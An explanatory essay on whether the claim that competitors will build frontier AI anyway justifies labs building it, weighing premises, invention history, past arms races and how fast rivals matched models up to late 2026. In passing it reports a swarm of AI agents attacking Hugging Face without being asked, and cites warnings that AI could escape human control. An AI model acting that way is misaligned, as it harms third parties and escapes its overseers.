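# Does the claim that competitors will build it anyway justify building frontier AI models?

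## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The inevitability argument is a common defense of frontier labs, the companies that train frontier models. The argument is that a company is justified in building a frontier model because its competitors would build one anyway. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

Most people who make this argument accept that their product could do harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, warns in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems could escape human control, help terrorists kill millions with biological weapons, or give a dictator decisive power over the rest of the world. A company whose chief executive gives such warnings about its product owes the public an explanation for making it, and part of Anthropic's explanation is that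 the technology is coming regardless.

### Frontier models and the labs that train them

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of human writing and other material, adjusting it at each step to predict that material slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and operate a computer. Each adjustment is simple. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as largely the product of repeating this step on "a hard-to-imagine amount of compute", or computing power.

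This repetition is expensive. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. So, roughly speaking, a lab with more money can buy a better model, and a lab that wants to keep up with its rivals has to spend too. According to Pachocki, OpenAI realized this around 2017 and sought far more compute than it had planned on. Compute requires chips, memory, data centers and electricity. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies competing for a limited supply of all these. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, adds that a lab has to divide what it gets between training new models and serving the users of existing ones. Labs seldom publish the cost of a single model, but Axios' *AI labs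 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the whole buildout "the most expensive infrastructure bet in history".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading labs in late 2026. Their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a number of Chinese companies, several of which release their models with open weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the finished model. Once they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The leading American labs keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead.

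Keeping weights private does not fully protect a lead, because rivals can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can train on the leader's model's answers to a large number of questions and gain some of its ability without repeating the research behind it. OpenAI hid the written-out reasoning of its o1-preview model from users, and Pachocki gives preventing distillation as a secondary reason. Distillation and open weights help rivals catch up quickly, which seems to support the claim that someone else would build the model anyway, but a rival that caught up by distilling the leader's model needed the leader to build it first.

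### How the labs put it

The plainest statement of the argument comes near the end of Amodei's January essay. Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because AI is too valuable and too simple to build, requiring little more than data and raw computation. Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Even if every company in the democratic world stopped, whether by agreement or by law, Amodei expects that authoritarian states would keep going and sees no way to persuade them to stop.

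Amodei concedes, with the word "nearly", that a company's abstention would cause some delay. He also leaves room for what he calls "a slight moderation". Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and use the resulting lead to build more carefully, while a common legal framework governed the race among their own companies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reasoned in much the same way. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) paraphrases him as telling the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's social consequences could then lose control of its future. Anthropic has also made the point as a company. Lawfare quotes its view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society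 the wider deliberation that a pause is supposed to allow.

Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on more than inevitability. He expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, thinks it can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Somebody who accepts all that has a reason to build AI even without competitors. The inevitability argument is needed mainly to persuade people who doubt those claims and think that building these models would be wrong if the lab alone decided whether they were built.

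### Four claims and a conclusion

"Others will build it" does not by itself yield "so we may". The step needs four claims:

1. The replacement claim: if this lab does not build the model, another will build a comparable one about as soon.
2. The no-acceleration claim: this lab's building does not make its rivals build sooner or faster.
3. The careful-builder claim: the outcome is better if this lab is at the frontier than if only its rivals are.
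4. The no-alternative claim: the lab has no better option, such as slowing down together with its rivals.

The conclusion is that the lab is justified in building.

If the replacement claim is false, a lab that abstained would make the capability arrive appreciably later, and a lab that went ahead would have to defend its model on the merits. Amodei (2026) gives a rough measure of how much delay would matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, he writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By that measure, a few weeks' delay would help little and eighteen months would help a great deal, so the replacement claim is a matter of degree.

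Labs most often leave unspoken the no-acceleration claim, that their own work doesn't speed up their rivals. Suppose lab A releases a model in January and lab B matches it in April. Lab A can say that holding back would have delayed such a model by only three months. But suppose B raised its money after investors saw A's earlier products, hurried because A was ahead, and trained partly on A's outputs. Without A, B might have needed two more years. That longer period is the counterfactual delay, which nobody observes directly, whereas anyone can calculate the three-month replication lag from the release dates. When the no-acceleration claim is false, a lab that cites its rivals' speed has partly caused that speed. Those rivals may still carry on now without the lab, which would help to defend its next model but do much less to defend the earlier models that prompted them to compete.

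Without the claim that the lab is more careful than its rivals, the argument is at best an excuse. If a rival would have built the same thing at the same time and with the same care, the lab has made nothing better or worse, so it cannot present its work as a service to the public. If the lab is less careful than the rivals it displaces, it has done harm. More than one lab can be right in thinking that its presence makes the frontier safer, but not all of them can, because one of them is the least careful.

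The no-alternative claim matters because the argument usually compares only two courses, building at full speed and stepping aside alone. Building might well be better than stepping aside but worse than a third course, such as a limit on the speed of development that binds every lab. In that case, a lab could perhaps defend building for the time being, but hardly while it neglected, or lobbied against, the limit that would make the race unnecessary.

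### Three versions of the argument

People who say that someone else will build it have different rivals in mind. In the commercial version, the rival is any competitor, and the worry is that the firm won't survive. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis says of Google in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*. This version doesn't rely on the careful-builder claim, because a firm can lose its customers to a scrupulous rival as easily as to a reckless one.

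In a second version of the argument, the competitor who would build it anyway is a less careful company. This reasoning is behind Altman's remark and the founding of Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic set out to make AI less dangerous across the whole industry than it would have been without the company. Part of the plan was a race to the top, in which a careful lab's example pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Pachocki gives a related reason, saying that the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI.

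In the last version, the competitor is an authoritarian state, in practice China. Anthropic holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". However strong this argument is for countries, it supports an individual American lab less than it may appear to. If Anthropic stepped back, OpenAI and Google would still keep the United States ahead. The argument gives a democracy a reason to have some lab at the frontier, perhaps several for insurance, but justifying Anthropic in particular also requires the earlier claim about how careful it is.

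### Whether it pays and whether it is right

The commercial version of the argument addresses whether building pays, not whether it is right. The two questions can have different answers. In a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios draws in its headline, each lab does better by pressing on whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slowed down. Pachocki comes close to saying this of OpenAI. He calls research into AI that improves itself "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", which is why OpenAI concentrates on it, but he does not think greatly accelerating the field is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

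The two questions are related, because a lab that cannot pay for compute cannot be a careful presence at the frontier. The second version of the argument therefore needs some commercial success to work, which makes a lab's motives hard to judge from outside. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observes that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large corporate customers, and that Amodei's January essay is in part a very long marketing message. Kahn does not think this makes Amodei insincere, and it need not. But a lab's conviction that building is right is weak evidence that it is, because the lab would have a strong incentive to build even without that conviction.

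### Second thoughts, and a flat rejection

By the autumn of 2026, the lab leaders Amodei and Altman had shifted to calling publicly for slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. In his September essay, Amodei gives two causes for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He still maintains that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he also calls building too fast "reckless". He proposes pacing, which means slowing capability progress without halting it so that safety work can keep up.

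Amodei's argument changed mainly in its claim that there is no alternative. In January, Amodei allowed for a slight slowdown; by September, Amodei considered slowing down necessary, though mostly as a joint effort. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but the limits on speed depend on coordination across the industry. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reads that condition as an admission of how much pressure commercial and geopolitical competition put on safety. Amodei's November essay also concedes that, although a leading lab has more power to pull the others toward good practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The essay still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

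Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the premise. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation can change where that is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the company currently winning the race help set its rules. His argument is compatible with a narrow form of the replacement claim, that another lab would probably step in under today's rules, but he disputes that those rules are fixed. Amodei himself calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that everyone will build regardless could fulfill itself in the same way, if enough investors and engineers act on it.

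### What evidence would settle each claim

Dates help test the replacement claim by showing how long rivals took to match each new model and how often, in other technologies, several teams independently arrived at the same invention. As labs A and B illustrate, dates cannot settle the no-acceleration claim. That requires evidence of why firms invested when they did, such as internal correspondence (for example, OpenAI's founding emails), budgets, and changes of plan that followed a competitor's release.

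To judge the careful-builder claim, we need to know whether the supposedly careful lab behaved differently when caution cost it money, and whether its rivals copied its safety practices or only its products. The no-alternative claim depends on whether competitors can make and verify an agreement to slow down, what competition law lets them promise one another, and what China would do. Formal models of races help show when such an agreement would hold. The fortunes of companies that held back or came late are evidence about whether building pays.

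Records of this kind cannot establish the final step, from the four claims to the conclusion that the lab is justified. That step depends on whether a person who does something harmful is any less responsible because someone else was ready to do it, which is a question for moral philosophy. Experimental economists have studied how readily people use this excuse, which they call the replacement excuse, but that does not show whether the excuse is a good one.

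## How can a claim that a technology is inevitable be tested?

The claim that "someone will build it anyway" is testable only once it specifies who will build what, by when and in what form. Given enough time, it is true of almost anything useful, so it doesn't help a lab defend what it plans to build next year. Amodei's version, that others would build AI "nearly as fast", does address speed, but "nearly" could mean a delay of six weeks or two years.

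Who could use the rival's model and what it could do matter as much as when it would be finished. If a rival would finish a month later but publish its weights, a lab that holds back delays the technology by a month and loses any say over who can use it. If the rival's model would match the lab's in general ability but, unlike the lab's, couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, the rival wouldn't have replaced the capability people were worried about.

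### Counterfactual delay

The replacement claim is about counterfactual delay, which is how much later a capability would have arrived if a given lab had not built it. In a hypothetical example, a lab releases a model in January, and its nearest rival, left to its own plans, would have released a comparable model in May. The January release alarms the lab's rivals, who shift money and staff to bring their next, more capable models forward by three months, to October instead of the following January.

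| Level of capability | If the lab builds | If the lab holds back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January model | January | May | 4 months |
| The rivals' next models | October | The following January | 3 months |

A lab that says it beat its rival by only four months has counted the first row and left out the second, which may matter more. The four-month effect ends in May, when the capability would have existed anyway, but if the rivals keep to their faster schedule, every later generation also comes three months early. If the lab repeats this with four models in a row, and each release pulls the rivals forward by another three months, the frontier ends up a year ahead of where it would have been. Amodei thinks that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk. The effects probably wouldn't add up to a full year, because a rival that is already working as fast as it can is hard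 to speed up.

Release dates can hide the counterfactual delay. Suppose the rival also rushed its matching model and released it in February. An observer would then see a replication lag of one month, although the counterfactual delay was still four months. Rivals' efforts to catch up shorten the observed lag and so make the leader look more replaceable.

No one can observe what would have happened if the lab had held back, so every test is indirect. Kevin Kelly, a writer who believes that technologies follow inevitable paths, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that without a time machine there can be no "indisputable proof". He relies on other evidence: trends in technological progress that hold steady when people try to shift them, technologies that appeared in the same order on different continents in ancient times without contact between them, and inventions that several people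 made independently.

### Independent invention

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railroad, and Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

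Such lists show that independent invention happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from all the ideas in a field. The best comes from structural biology, where scientists deposit each finished protein model in a shared databank before they publish. The deposits usually stay confidential until publication, so the databank records cases where two teams were solving the same protein without seeing each other's results. That happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications.

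Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how long it would take for somebody else to publish the same idea. If the chance stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, then after twenty years nobody else would have published most of the ideas (54 to 67 percent).

Important ideas are different because more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked for other plausibly independent attempts at about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found such attempts for 105 of them, counting workable descriptions and serious failures. In 72 cases, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The rate barely changed over the period or between kinds of technology.

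Frontier models belong with the ideas whose value people can see in advance, so this evidence favors the labs, though less so on timing. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance each year of being discovered a second time, which leaves a 12 percent chance that nobody else has found it after twenty years. At that rate, though, the chance of a second discovery doesn't pass 50 percent until the seventh year. An invention can therefore be close to inevitable over two decades and still arrive several years later without its first inventor. The gaps between inventors in Potter's cases also vary widely. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their jet engines within about a year of each other, while Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804 and Samuel Morse started on his, apparently unaware of the earlier work, in 1832.

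Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust but the branches and twigs could have grown elsewhere. Soviet and American mathematicians, partly cut off from each other during the Cold War, each left whole areas of the field to the other. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on similar problems. For AI, the branches might include how well a developer understands its model, what safeguards the model has, and who controls it. These could differ even if somebody was bound to train a very capable model around now.

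The sociologist Robert Merton, who helped establish the study of repeated discovery, accepted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that if one discoverer had failed, another would have succeeded, since another did. But he added that this inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others worked on it without success.

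### How many others could build it, and would

Merton concluded from this that if funders cut the number of teams working on a hard problem to save money, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. The same holds when a team drops out by choice, though the size of the effect depends on how many teams remain.

Suppose each lab has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem within the year, independently of the others. With five labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, and if one withdraws it falls only to 76 percent. With two labs, the chance is 51 percent, and a withdrawal cuts it to 30 percent. One lab's withdrawal therefore matters much less when many others are working on the problem. But if five labs all follow the methods and spending of one leader, they are closer to a single lab than to five independent ones, and the leader's withdrawal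 would lower the chance of success by more than this calculation suggests.

A count of possible builders should include only those who are both able and willing. Potter notes that several chemists tried to make ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Other actors could build a technology but don't intend to. Frontier models are so expensive that few companies can build them, which counts against the claim that competitors will build them anyway. But the visible rewards make nearly all of those few companies willing.

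### What a quick copy proves

A short replication lag often shows only that a technology is easy to copy, not that the leader made little difference. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, and a list of double inventions might well include them. But Hancock apparently began work on his process after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and reverse-engineered it, so the lag between them does not show how long he would have taken without the sample. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Its design closely followed the American one, which Soviet spies had obtained, so the four years are a poor guide to when Soviet physicists would have built a bomb by themselves.

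A competitor that sees a product work learns, even without a sample or a spy, that the goal is reachable and roughly which approach reaches it. Its investors also become less nervous. When leaders keep their results secret, followers can go years without finding the right approach. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for controlling a nuclear reaction. Leo Szilard had recently persuaded American scientists to keep their own results secret, so, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the Germans could not find the mistake by reading the journals. They had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and expensive.

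The better test is to check what the rivals were doing before they saw the result. In 1876, Elisha Gray went to the patent office with his telephone a few hours after Alexander Graham Bell, so he can't have got the idea from Bell's success. The protein databank works as a test for the same reason. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a competitor had ordered the chips, hired the staff or begun the training run before the leader's model came out. If the competitor did those things only afterwards, a lag of a few months between the two models is only weak evidence for the replacement claim.

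### How belief in a race can start one

Rivals respond to what they think others are doing, and they may be wrong. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a simple game to show how much can depend on these beliefs. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Building a powerful AI costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. But if anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. The table gives one player's average result.

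| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

If both build, each loses one unit for building and has an even chance of losing ten more, which averages −6. A player who builds alone is as likely to win ten as to lose ten, and so loses only the one unit on average. Each player therefore does best to build if the rival builds and hold back if the rival holds back. Both would much prefer that nobody builds, and neither has a reason to depart from that outcome. But each has to guess what the other will do, and with these numbers building is the better bet once the chance that the rival will build exceeds one in five. Two players who both want to hold back will therefore both build if each has this modest suspicion of the other, and each will then see the suspicion confirmed.

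Grace made up the payoffs, and the result depends on them. If disaster is unlikely enough, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes an ordinary arms race. If disaster is nearly certain, building is never the better choice. With her payoffs, the copying pattern appears only when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent, which is higher than most people's estimates. But she counts extinction as no worse than losing your wealth to a competitor. For anyone who thinks it is far worse, the pattern appears at much lower odds of disaster. Grace concludes only that it isn't obvious that AI is an arms race, and that the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives even when the incentives don't support it.

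Another test is what the winner would gain. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. He treats nuclear weapons as the exception, because a country either has them or doesn't, whereas a country two years behind in AI just has slightly worse AI. A lead would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself so fast that a few months' advantage became enormous, and in that case, he argues, nobody would have time to make the system safe. It is therefore inconsistent to call AI an ordinary technology and also say that we must win the race.

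That argument is stronger for countries than for companies, since coming second can ruin a company. It is also a little weaker now because, by Amodei's account, AI had begun to speed up its own development by September 2026, which makes a lead worth more. Still, nothing yet resembles the overnight leap Alexander had in mind.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the best-documented case of a race against a rival, Germany, that turned out not to be racing. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, German government research began the following April, and according to the Department of Energy's history, the two sides still looked even in October 1940.

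American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own side, and his warning also helped his case for speeding up the American program. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly spare the resources for.

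*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have done. It finds that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible if a determined project had begun by about the middle of 1940, but none did. That spring in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls took only days to write a memorandum on how a bomb would work, but nobody in Germany produced an equivalent for the government to act on. The paper concludes that the German bomb program “was never started” and so did not fail. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the German scientists did work as hard as they could with what they had, but he agrees with Popp, de Klerk and Reed that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

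Signs of this reached the Allies well before the end of the war. In the first few years of the war, Peierls searched German physics journals for evidence of a crash program and was reassured by what he found. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while "definite possibilities" remained. His caution was understandable, but little short of Germany's defeat could have met his standard of proof. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of them that it had been in one.

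The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Wellerstein, he was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left for this reason. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that others most often stayed because they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. According to Popp et al., the project also had immense momentum by then.

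People in several countries had thought of an atomic bomb, as the study of repeated invention would predict, but few countries decided to pay for one. Fear of Germany was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project but not to finish it. An argument based on what a rival is doing needs rechecking as the rival's position changes, and the people who run a large project have little incentive to do that.

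### The missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes a second mistaken race, besides the one for the bomb. In the late 1950s many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to Belfield, the Soviets had decided against a build-up in 1958, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he didn't have. Satellite photographs exposed the mistake. In September 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

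The correction did not stop the American build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built a large force later in the 1960s. It had other motives, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so nobody can say how much of that force was a reply to the American one. But Grace's game would at least predict this sequence, in which one side arms against a threat that doesn't exist and the threat appears some years later.

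A prediction that a rival will build a weapon anyway can also be correct, as it would have been for Soviet biological weapons in 1972. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention that banned them. It then secretly expanded its program, much of it behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat, until the program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992.

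Even a true claim that the Soviet Union would build biological weapons anyway didn't mean the United States should build them, because American officials had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones. The Soviet program also depended partly on what its managers believed about the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a trick. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections that could have shown them otherwise. A country's restraint gives a rival no reason to slow down if the rival can't see it or doesn't believe it.

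### Technologies that people held back

One can test the claim that every valuable technology gets built as soon as it is feasible by looking for counterexamples, and Grace lists quite a few. Scientists paused some early recombinant DNA experiments, then agreed on guidelines for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year, which shows that holding back can be the wrong choice.

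The genetic modification of human embryos is closer to the case that labs describe. A country that pursued it might expect an advantage over its competitors, yet hardly any country does, even without a binding agreement among them all. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison, and his willingness to go ahead did not set off a race. It probably helped that the benefits were distant and uncertain and that no company was earning billions from the technology, whereas frontier labs already have customers.

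Grace replies that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year. The example fits AI's past better than its present. Researchers neglected penicillin because they did not realize how valuable it was, and no large technology company in 2026 is similarly unaware of AI's value. In 2016, before anyone had shown what larger models could do, a long delay of this kind was much easier to imagine.

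Counting these cases would not give a reliable probability, because the people who compiled each collection were looking for a particular kind of case. AI Impacts, a research group, collects "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding candidates by brainstorming and asking around, then choosing a promising one to study. Belfield picked his two races as cautionary tales, and Ogburn and Thomas looked for inventions with several inventors.

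Cases chosen in this way can still refute a sweeping claim, because one counterexample is enough. They show that people don't always build what they can and that fear of a rival is sometimes justified. They also suggest what evidence to look for in a new dispute. The Allies could have learned more, and sooner, from German budgets and staffing than from reasoning about what a clever enemy would do. For frontier models, the corresponding evidence is what each lab had planned and paid for before its competitor's release, and most of it is in the labs' own files.

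## How quickly have rivals matched each new model?

Rivals took between seven months and two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, depending on what counts as a match. In November 2026, a rival took about a week to match the best model then available. The replacement claim is therefore much easier to believe about a model built now than about one built in 2020.

Any estimate of how long rivals take to match a model depends on how one decides that two models are comparable. It also depends on whether one uses the dates when labs finished the models or the dates when they announced them, which are often months apart.

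### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its type. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied what followed through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, meaning that it uses all its weights on every word, and was trained with at least about as much compute as GPT-3. For each model, he asked how the developer had acquired the capability. Some developers could use what others had openly published, some set out to replicate GPT-3, and some arrived at a similar model through incremental research, by making small changes to known methods.

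The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which the Google-owned lab DeepMind finished in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It was also the first model with openly released weights to match GPT-3. Between Gopher and OPT-175B, the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced a model of about GPT-3's size, and Microsoft and Nvidia jointly announced a larger one.

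Nobody outside DeepMind could have calculated the seven-month figure at the time, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021. OpenAI had also delayed publishing GPT-3, and both companies seem to have waited partly because they worried about what people might do with such models. The delays probably slowed other developers considerably, since GPT-3 was very influential once it was public and the Gopher paper contained a good deal of information about training large models.

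In a companion article, *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier finds that the main obstacle for followers was getting enough compute, and the next was finding people with the necessary skills. Free software for training large models and publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped followers up.

That last finding weakens the replacement claim for GPT-3, because without the publicity rivals would probably have taken longer. Meta's model is the clearest case, since its team set out to replicate GPT-3. Gopher is harder to judge. DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020, so it had about five months to react to the GPT-3 paper, but a lab with DeepMind's staff and access to Google's computers might have trained a large language model around then anyway.

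### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published almost nothing about how it had built the model. Google announced Gemini Ultra nine months later, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus three months after that. Google and Anthropic each said that its model beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it chose to report.

An outside measure, which is better evidence than tests a company chooses itself, gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead on this index in June 2024, according to ProPakistani. By then OpenAI had improved on the original GPT-4 more than once, so Anthropic must have matched the original sooner. The lag for GPT-4 was therefore between nine and fifteen months.

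OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months testing and adjusting it before release. OpenAI's lead may have been longer than the release dates suggest, unless Google and Anthropic waited equally long to release their own finished models.

Developers of open-weight models were further behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared open and closed models on four benchmarks, scoring each against the best result of its period. Open models took about sixteen months to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model from March 2023, and did so when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. They took about seven months to catch up with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. DeepSeek V3 closed that gap in December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

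### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and published the weights of the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, counting from o1-preview's release.

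DeepSeek had less to copy than Meta did when it replicated GPT-3, because OpenAI kept o1-preview's training method and written-out reasoning to itself. But DeepSeek was already working in the same direction in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, when it published the algorithm it later used to train R1. The algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Work that predates the leader's result is good evidence for the replacement claim.

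However, OpenAI's own work may have helped DeepSeek catch up. When OpenAI announced o1, every competitor learned that this kind of training worked and that the model did better when it had longer to think. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, but perhaps not by January.

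### The leading American labs in 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI scores them at 155.3 and 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with a score of 156.6, and Meta's Muse Spark followed in April with 155.1. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the four models are too close to rank reliably. For comparison, the original GPT-4 scored 126.

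The lead then changed hands several times. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which had 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had set a record of 174. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names them as the top two models on the index.

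Models that tie overall can still differ in particular skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored three points below Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), uses a different benchmark, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. If the worry is about one dangerous skill, how far rivals lag in that skill matters more than how far they lag on average.

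In his November essay, while explaining why Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The index scores support the first estimate. If anything, the American labs have recently been closer than that.

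### Open-weight and Chinese models

Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the important releases between January and August 2026, and all of them came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a rough guide to the lag of Chinese models, though some Chinese companies keep their best weights private.

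Raschka measures this lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

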